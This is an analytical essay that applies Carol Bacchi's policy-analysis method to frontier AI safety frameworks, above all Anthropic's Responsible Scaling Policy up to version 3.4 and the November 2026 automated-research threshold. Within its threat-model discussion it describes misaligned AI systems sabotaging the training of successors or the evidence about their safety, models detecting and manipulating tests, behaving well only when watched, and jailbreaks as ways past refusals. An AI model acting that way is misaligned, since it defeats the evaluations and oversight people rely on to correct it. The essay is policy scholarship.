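# How frontier AI safety frameworks define the problem of AI risk

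## The method of analysis and the documents it is applied to

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most of the harms in these documents are very large, such as an epidemic that someone starts on purpose, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that its developers can no longer stop. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers to produce a similar document.

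A company that writes a framework has to take a position on what the danger is, where it comes from and who should deal with it, but it can do this without arguing for that position. Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide, developed a method for identifying such implicit positions in policies, called "What's the Problem Represented to be?" (WPR). Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies have applied it to the EU's AI Act, in a study that Bacchi recommends as a model, but nobody seems to have applied it to company frameworks. Most of the readings below are therefore new, and they are inferences from the documents' wording.

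### From threat model to decision

Most frameworks follow the same sequence, beginning with a threat model, which is a specific account of who or what could cause harm with an AI model, and by what steps. For example, a person with a biology degree who wants to release a dangerous virus has to choose a strain, obtain it, grow it and spread it. If she would normally fail at growing it because her cultures keep dying and she has nobody to ask, a model that could work out what went wrong would remove that obstacle.

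The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. In this example, the threshold might be the ability to help a novice complete the laboratory work. Evaluations then test how close the model is to the threshold. Biologists may write questions for the model, or the developer may run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work without it. The trial measures the model's uplift, the extra ability it gives someone, by comparing what the two groups can do.

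If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards, which are any measures meant to lower risk. They include refusals, monitoring of what users ask for, delay, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Someone at the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

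The order of the steps matters because a danger without a threat model gets no threshold, so no evaluation tests for it, and nobody has to ask whether the safeguards against it are sufficient. A safeguard that the company built for another danger may still happen to protect against it. For example, security that keeps spies away from the model's weights also keeps out fraudsters.

Threat models fall roughly into two groups, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. Loss of control is harm from a model acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot reliably stop. The three threat models METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the same three for the main companies and treats biological weapons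 and cyberattacks as misuse. Automated research does not fit either group well, because it could cause harm without anyone intending it or the model disobeying anyone. The worry is more that development could move too fast for people to check. Some frameworks add models that copy themselves from server to server, manipulate people on a large scale, or behave well only while someone is watching. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

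Uplift is always measured against a baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI compared the model's help with the tools a novice could have used in 2021. Meta asked what its model would "uniquely enable". These choices reflect a recurring distinction in the frameworks between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk a developer's models pose after safeguards, whatever other developers do, while marginal risk is the risk those models add to that already posed by other models and tools.

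Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new model would, by itself, raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by one percentage point, and that a rival's model already on sale gives the same people the same help. The new model's absolute risk is one percentage point, but its marginal risk may be close to zero, because anyone who would misuse it can already misuse the other. Considering marginal risk is reasonable, since withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody. However, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people can do without AI, and warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. If each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, no single release seems dangerous enough to stop, even as the total risk grows.

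### How the documents spread

METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more did so later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

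Legislators meanwhile built on the companies' frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Illinois followed when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as the public radio station WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

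The documents change quickly. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, so any reading of a framework needs a date. They also vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median.

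### What's the Problem Represented to be?

Bacchi came to her method through studying affirmative action. In the mid-1990s she compared policies in six countries and noticed that treating affirmative action as kindness to the needy took attention away from the people who already had the advantages. In *WPR a short history* (2025), she also recalls a radio programme about two psychologists who held that how we look at things determines what we do about them. She reversed this idea, reasoning that one can tell from people's proposals what they believe has to change.

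That is the premise of WPR. A proposal carries within it an account of what is wrong, and why, and Bacchi calls this account a problem representation. The analyst starts from the proposal and works backwards. Six questions guide the reading, and a seventh step turns them on the analyst. In paraphrase, from Bacchi's *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012), they are:

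1. What does the proposal imply that the problem is?
2. What must one take for granted for this to make sense?
3. How did this way of representing the problem arise?
4. What does it leave unexamined, and how else could one think about the matter?
5. What effects does it have?
6. Who spreads and defends it, and where, and how could others challenge or replace it?
7. What do these questions turn up when the analyst puts them to her own proposals?

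Whatever question 4 turns up is a silence: something a problem representation leaves unexamined, whether or not its authors are aware of it.

Question 5 covers three kinds of effect. Discursive effects are limits on what people can think or say about a subject. Subjectification effects concern how a policy casts people, as when gambling policy divides the "problem gambler" from the "recreational gambler". Lived effects are what the policy does to people's lives. In a keynote address, *The WPR approach* (2022), Bacchi proposed a fourth kind, objectification, in which practices turn a jumble of things into one definite object. Her example is "traffic", which officials, engineers and newspapers made out of everything that went on in a street. The original three are enough here. In the same address, she warns that by "effects" she means something closer to "implications" than to measurable results.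 An analyst can therefore argue from a framework's wording alone that it makes some question hard to raise, but would need other evidence to show that a company then acted differently.

Bacchi's usual example is a government that wants more women in senior, well-paid posts and offers them training courses. The analysis works backwards from the courses to the problem they imply, which is women's lack of training. The policy assumes that people rise according to the skills they have acquired, and in *Blending approaches?* Bacchi traces it to a particular understanding of the individual. The courses may well help, but they leave unexamined how promotion panels choose, who looks after the children, and why the men in senior posts never needed a course. Discussion turns instead to course places and completion rates. Women are treated as people who lack something, and some give up their evenings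 to remedy a lack that may not have been what held them back.

The same steps work on a rule about AI, such as this invented one: "Developers must test models for weapons knowledge before release." The rule places the problem in the model, because that is what developers must test, and at release, because that is the deadline. It also places the problem in the users, because knowledge inside a model harms nobody until someone asks for it.

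The rule makes sense only if one assumes that tests can detect the knowledge and that a developer will search thoroughly for it despite preferring not to find it. The rule does not address how the company uses the model internally before release, what happens if a spy copies it before then, or any harm the model might do that no user requested. One effect of the rule is that "safe" tends to come to mean "passed the test". Another is that users are treated as suspects while developers do the testing, and the model may refuse to help a virology student with her ordinary coursework.

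A government with the same fear of biological weapons could instead require companies that make DNA to order to check every customer and every sequence. Under that rule, the problem would lie in the supply of materials, at the point of sale, and the duty would fall on a firm that may never have used a language model. Both rules could be good, and a government could adopt both, but each on its own makes a different set of safeguards look complete.

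### Intentions and frames

WPR studies policy texts rather than what the people behind a policy believe or want. Bacchi writes in *Introducing WPR* (2021) that problem representations lodge in texts and "not in the heads of individuals". Her reason is theoretical and comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. She argues in *WPR and "intentionality"* that people form their aims within ways of thinking they did not choose, so an analysis that begins with their motives takes for granted the ways of thinking she wants to study.

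There is also a practical reason not to ask why a company wrote its framework. It might be frightened, or want to reassure customers or head off regulation, and outsiders seldom have the evidence to tell. They can read what the document obliges the company to do without knowing the motive. However, critics complain that WPR neglects lobbyists and policy makers, and also what happens when officials put a policy into practice. Bacchi accepts that questions about particular actors remain. If a company lobbied for a convenient definition, WPR will not reveal it, though letters and records of meetings might.

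WPR also differs from frame analysis, which looks at how political actors present an issue, for example whether they present AI as an arms race or as a consumer product that needs a safety label. Bacchi instead looks for the deep-seated "ways of thinking" (*Comparing WPR and critical discourse analysis*, 2018) that make a proposal seem reasonable and that speakers on both sides may share.

Malin Rönnblom and Rosalind Edwards, who have taught and reviewed a lot of WPR work, report in *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach* (2025) that people who set out to do WPR often drift into listing the problems a policy mentions. They suspect that some do this to be fair to the policy makers' intentions. In their example, a gender equality policy may complain of men's privileges while its measures are mostly about changing women. An analyst using WPR would infer the problem from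 the measures. Likewise, a company might open its framework with a warning about AI that escapes human control, and then fill the rest with tests of whether a user could get help with a weapon. The analyst would then infer the problem from the tests.

### Three objections

An obvious objection is that the dangers may be real however anyone describes them. A virus, for example, kills people whatever a policy calls it. Bacchi's statements on this are in tension. Her 2012 introduction denies that the method ignores the troubling conditions in people's lives, and rejects the idea that one truth is as good as any other. Elsewhere she insists that there are only problem representations and no problems as such, and quotes the sociologist Mitchell Dean: "There is no such thing as risk in reality".

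The sections below rely only on the weaker part of Bacchi's view, that the way a document describes a danger affects which tests a company runs, who runs them and what result it accepts. This holds even if the danger is entirely real. WPR can't show how big the danger is, so anyone who wants to know whether AI models help people to make weapons also needs evidence from evaluations and incidents. Bacchi would probably call it backsliding to accept only this part of her view. *Why does WPR start from "proposals"?* criticises two studies that she otherwise admires for treating a policy as one way of seeing a problem that exists independently of the policy.

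A second objection is that a document's limited scope does not imply that the risks it omits are unimportant. A developer that leaves fraud out of its framework may forbid it in its terms of use, and data protection law may cover what the framework leaves out about privacy. This is correct, so the word "silence" is not meant as a criticism here.

A document's limited scope matters when people rely on the document for more than it covers. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. If customers or legislators come to treat compliance as proof that a company has its risks under control, the risks that its framework leaves out go unchecked, without anyone having decided that they should.

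The third objection, that an analyst can find a silence in any text, is harder to answer. Every document omits nearly everything, including many topics irrelevant to its purpose. Bacchi herself calls question 4 "both popular and dangerous", because it tempts people into crude readings in which every policy serves some dominant ideology. She suggests looking for alternatives to a given problem representation in the writings of critics, the views of groups who oppose the policy, and comparisons across periods, cultures or places.

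The sections below rely heavily on comparing successive versions of one company's framework, the frameworks of different companies, and European, American and Chinese documents. These comparisons show what a document of this type could have contained. For example, most frameworks do not deal with unlawful discrimination, but a few do. Such a document can therefore cover it, and one can reasonably ask what in the others excludes it.

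### What counts as a silence

Even so, a missing topic proves little. The readings below use four kinds of evidence that an omission is significant, all from the operative parts of a document, which are the parts that give instructions.

Four kinds of evidence show what a framework leaves out. The first is an inclusion criterion, a condition that a danger must meet before the developer will track it. If a harm has to be sudden to qualify, slow harms are excluded however large they grow. The second is a definition, which can exclude harms less visibly. If "catastrophe" means a certain number of deaths in a single event, the same number of deaths spread across separate events does not qualify. The third is an express exclusion, a statement that something lies outside the document, which needs the least interpretation. The fourth is the assignment of duties. If every duty in a framework falls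 on the developer's own staff, nobody outside the company has a part in judging whether enough has been done, even if the introduction welcomes outside scrutiny. If a topic is absent and none of these four explains why, the absence is worth a remark at most.

In Step 7, researchers apply the same questions to their own analysis. Bacchi notes that most users of WPR skip this step, but she gives an example of what it can reveal. Weier and Farrugia had used WPR to study Australia's decision to require a prescription for low-dose codeine. When they applied the questions to their own alternatives, they found that they had taken the notion of chronic pain for granted and left out pleasure altogether.

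An analysis of published frameworks has its own problem representation. It implies that the trouble lies in how documents define risk, so a reader could wrongly conclude that better definitions would make AI safe. A company could define every danger well and still fail to run the tests. Bacchi counts the choice of texts as itself an act of interpretation. This kind of analysis can closely examine companies that publish detailed frameworks, but not those that publish nothing, which may well be more dangerous. Developers and officials wrote nearly all the frameworks, so people whom AI might harm appear in them, if at all, only as others describe them.

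Given those limits, the following sections analyze every document using four questions. These are narrower than Bacchi's and come mostly from her first, second and fourth.

1. Which threat models does the document contain, and who or what does the harm in them?
2. What does it treat as the cause? This could be the abilities of the model, but also a malicious user, a thief, or a rival's haste.
3. Who is the responsible party, the actor whom the document charges with preventing the harm or with judging whether enough has been done?
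4. Which safeguards would be adequate if its account of the problem were right?

The answer to the fourth question depends heavily on the answers to the other three. In the invented rule about weapons knowledge, the threat is a malicious user, the cause is what the model knows, and the responsible party is the developer. A filter that reliably blocked the dangerous questions would then be enough. If the threat is the same but the cause is a race between developers that leaves no time for proper tests, the filter no longer looks adequate, because nobody will know whether it works.

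## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its framework eight times since 2023. The catastrophes it fears have stayed much the same, but its account of what would cause them has changed, and its duties have changed along with that account. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

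### From a dangerous model to a collective action problem

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by restating the company's 2023 promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptably low. According to Williams and Freund, the first version defined levels of model ability and matched each with the safeguards it required, which the company called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not prepare adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level.

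That promise implies that the problem is a mismatch within one company, whose model can do more than its safeguards can contain. On this view, which leaves out other developers, Anthropic creates the danger by building the model and can end it by building better safeguards or stopping development.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 changed many details about how much protection a given model needs, but they kept the duty to provide that protection or stop. Version 2.0, for example, no longer treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 no longer required the ASL-3 security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

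Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, was a complete rewrite. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem", in which everyone would do better if all held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one of them paused to work on safety while the others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

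On this account, a single company can't solve the problem, however good its safeguards are, so Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best way to put them into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Responsibility for keeping the total risk low then falls to a body that mostly doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's own part is to set an example, work on unsolved technical problems and lobby for this oversight.

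Most of what Anthropic still promises to do unilaterally is in two new kinds of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and says it will openly grade itself on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what the company's models can do, what protects against misuse and sabotage, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it. They cover all publicly released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports.

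### Four threat models

The centre of version 3.4 is a table with four rows, one for each threat model.

The row on non-novel chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help them make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Lack of skill holds these people back today, so the risk comes from a model supplying that skill to someone who already intends harm. Safeguards therefore have to prevent such people from getting the model's help, mainly by blocking dangerous answers and resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its refusals.

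For novel weapons, Anthropic assumes a much stronger attacker. This could be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, lacking only one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new agent. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for that specialist in an attack at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests measuring the difference the model makes against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that the threshold doesn't rise each time a competitor releases a new model. Because a team like this might also steal the model, Anthropic puts more weight on security here.

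The Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Such a system might carry out sabotage, "either deliberately or inadvertently", that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe, even if nobody intends one. Anthropic expects systems to reach this threshold first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and a company could cross this one through usage alone, by relying on the same model more or giving it more access.

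The row on automated research treats speed as the cause of the risk. Anthropic is worried about AI that does, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large expert teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI itself, fast enough to upset international security or the balance of power. This could happen even if the model obeyed every instruction and all its users meant well. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields and partly because faster AI progress would bring on all the other threats sooner. A model that transformed weapons development but not AI research would therefore fit the description of the danger but not meet the test.

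The policy's table has no row for cyberattacks, which most companies' frameworks cover. It also has none for nuclear or radiological weapons, although version 2.1 grouped these with chemical and biological weapons in a single threshold. Anthropic says that it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and that it wants the document to focus on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". This is a loose criterion for inclusion, since a danger qualifies if the company gives it priority. The policy leaves more exact criteria to the Risk Reports, which must explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assessed.

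### What the company plans and what it recommends

For each threat model the table sets Anthropic's own plan beside its recommendation to the industry.

| Threat model | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ASL-3 ones: filters, vetted access, bug bounties, security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model |
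| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind |
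| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, better jailbreak-hunting, externally reviewed Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

The plan mostly lists actions to take rather than the things the recommendation says to demonstrate. Anthropic could log every step of its AI development, as planned, and still be unable to argue convincingly that its models are safe.

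The gap between the two columns varies by row. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously for non-novel weapons and misaligned systems, but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt and models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons. Its promise is weakest for automated research, where it thinks everything else could go wrong fastest. There it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry and can't guarantee "the safety level of AI this advanced".

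The collective action argument also affects how much security Anthropic recommends. At the automated-research threshold, it recommends roughly the fourth level on a scale by the research organisation RAND, enough to make model theft hard for well-resourced attackers. But it would calibrate this to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. An agreement between companies could therefore reduce the security they need, since developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against one another.

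### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A lists the conditions under which Anthropic still promises to delay. Two of its three scenarios depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it has crossed the automated-research threshold.

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
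- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it does.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

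The appendix does not require a delay in the case between the first two, where several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. Yet the introduction gives this case as the reason for rewriting the policy. The commitments to slow down apply when Anthropic is comfortably ahead or when everyone else is already careful, so they apply mostly when Anthropic would give up the least by slowing down.

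The duty to delay requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. In those cases, the duty doesn't arise. Earlier, from version 2.0, the policy placed the burden on the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds.

However, these are minimum commitments. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may also pause in other circumstances, and says in the appendix that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

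### Plain meanings and marginal risk

In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "catastrophic risk" means, broadly, the very worst outcomes advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the phrase in its plain meaning and deals separately with laws such as California's SB 53, which define the term with specific thresholds.

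Because the definition has no numerical threshold, it doesn't exclude harms that unfold slowly or fall a few deaths short of a cutoff. But it also gives outsiders no way to show that the company has left out a harm that belonged. The examples also set a very high bar. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week would be dreadful, but it is debatable whether it would have "fundamentally" destabilised a global system, and Anthropic's own staff would decide.

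The rules on marginal risk are tighter. Risk Reports must state the absolute risk, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument that its marginal risk is small plays a major role, the decision also needs higher-level approval.

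Anthropic may therefore argue from marginal risk, but it must do so openly. Its definition describes the argument as one that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies that other developers' behavior is fixed. In a collective action problem it isn't, because each developer decides what to do by watching the others, including Anthropic.

### Who decides

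Staff experts write the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who is in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The officer also rules on what the policy means. The two of them inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if a marginal risk argument is an important part of the report.

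Since February, the Trust has gained the power to request an external review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the Trust is an effective check on safety. He reads the company's share documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

External reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and publish their opinion of its evidence and reasoning, but they can't veto Anthropic's decisions. Normally they receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, though Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. A review is required if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's executive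 or governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown this, and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation.

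These arrangements fit oddly with the row on automated research, where the recommendation to the industry includes controls on malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The policy thus counts the chief executive among the people who might misuse the technology, yet its governance section makes the chief executive one of the two people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

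### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has had more trouble defining this threshold than any other. In 2025 the threshold had two levels: a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that could dramatically speed up progress. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting on its policy page that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would have liked. The row for this threshold in version 3.4 of the policy has no entry-level test.

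There are now two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
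2. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

In the policy's example of doubling, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in scale. At double the rate, the developer fits two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the increase is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *r*.

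Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If an AI system lets a researcher write code twice as fast but she still waits three weeks for a training run to finish, neither her output nor the rate of progress doubles.

Version 3.4 also specifies that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This would be the case if AI tools doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that keeps speeding up, whereas a steady trend might stay steady. AI could therefore take over a large share of a laboratory's research without meeting this test, as long as the overall pace stayed level. The threshold would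 then be crossed only if AI replaced the whole research staff.

### November 2026

In the autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

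The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a particular model and the other the direction of the whole research programme.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It concluded on 5 November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate and says AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

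The main public evidence is a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To illustrate the uncertainty, if the policy's example of 9-fold yearly growth is the baseline, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean growth of about 17-fold to 729-fold in a year, although an index score is not the same as effective scale.

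Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is a sound reason if one accepts the collective action argument, but the public has to take the redacted evidence on trust.

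The same difficulty had affected the August Risk Report. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. With 9-fold growth as the baseline, a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold growth in a year and a factor of 2 gives 81-fold, which is hardly enough of a difference to base a safety decision on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. By November,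 Cotra thought it had. She works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

Anthropic can apply the threshold based on what it expects as well as what it has observed. This makes sense because a benchmark score measures a model that researchers have already built, and a company that waited for the scores would act too late. But a forecast is harder to examine than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

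Version 3.4 required Anthropic to carry out its plan for automated research, whereas the company's 2023 promise would have required a pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had already started on the plan. It launched its ambitious security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks better than its bug-bounty participants could, at least for its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The plan also includes a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

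It is less clear whether external review and the promises to delay apply, because both depend on whether a model is highly capable, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without attributing this to any particular model. One could argue that a company expecting highly capable models soon "will imminently develop" one, which would meet one of the two conditions in the first scenario in Appendix A. The other condition requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

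### Broken promises and racing

Critics had objected to version 3 from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

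Both seem partly right. A policy with a revision clause isn't a contract, and nobody who read the clause could be certain that the commitment to pause would survive. But a company that publicly commits not to train a dangerous model expects people to believe it, and some will take a job or withhold criticism as a result. Anthropic also gave up the commitment before facing the situation it feared, having to pause while careless rivals went ahead.

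A broader attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November, shortly before the share sale. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control and concentrate power. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute made the same charge in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

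The company's own publications support the first accusation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. The claim about weakened pledges is also fair with respect to the duty to pause. The word "quietly" is less fair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic published with an explanation and a list of changes. It fits the events of November better, since Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page that it had met the threshold.

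The statement also represents the problem differently from the policy. It asks people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, which implies that the cause is one company's ambition. Anthropic attributes the problem to the relations between companies, for which no single company is to blame.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that version 3 is more candid than the policy it replaced. Perhaps no company under pressure could have honored the old promise to keep risk acceptable whatever competitors did, and readers can now see from the two columns how far Anthropic's plans fall short of what it thinks safety requires. Anthropic also gave METR access that few companies would have allowed, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for that.

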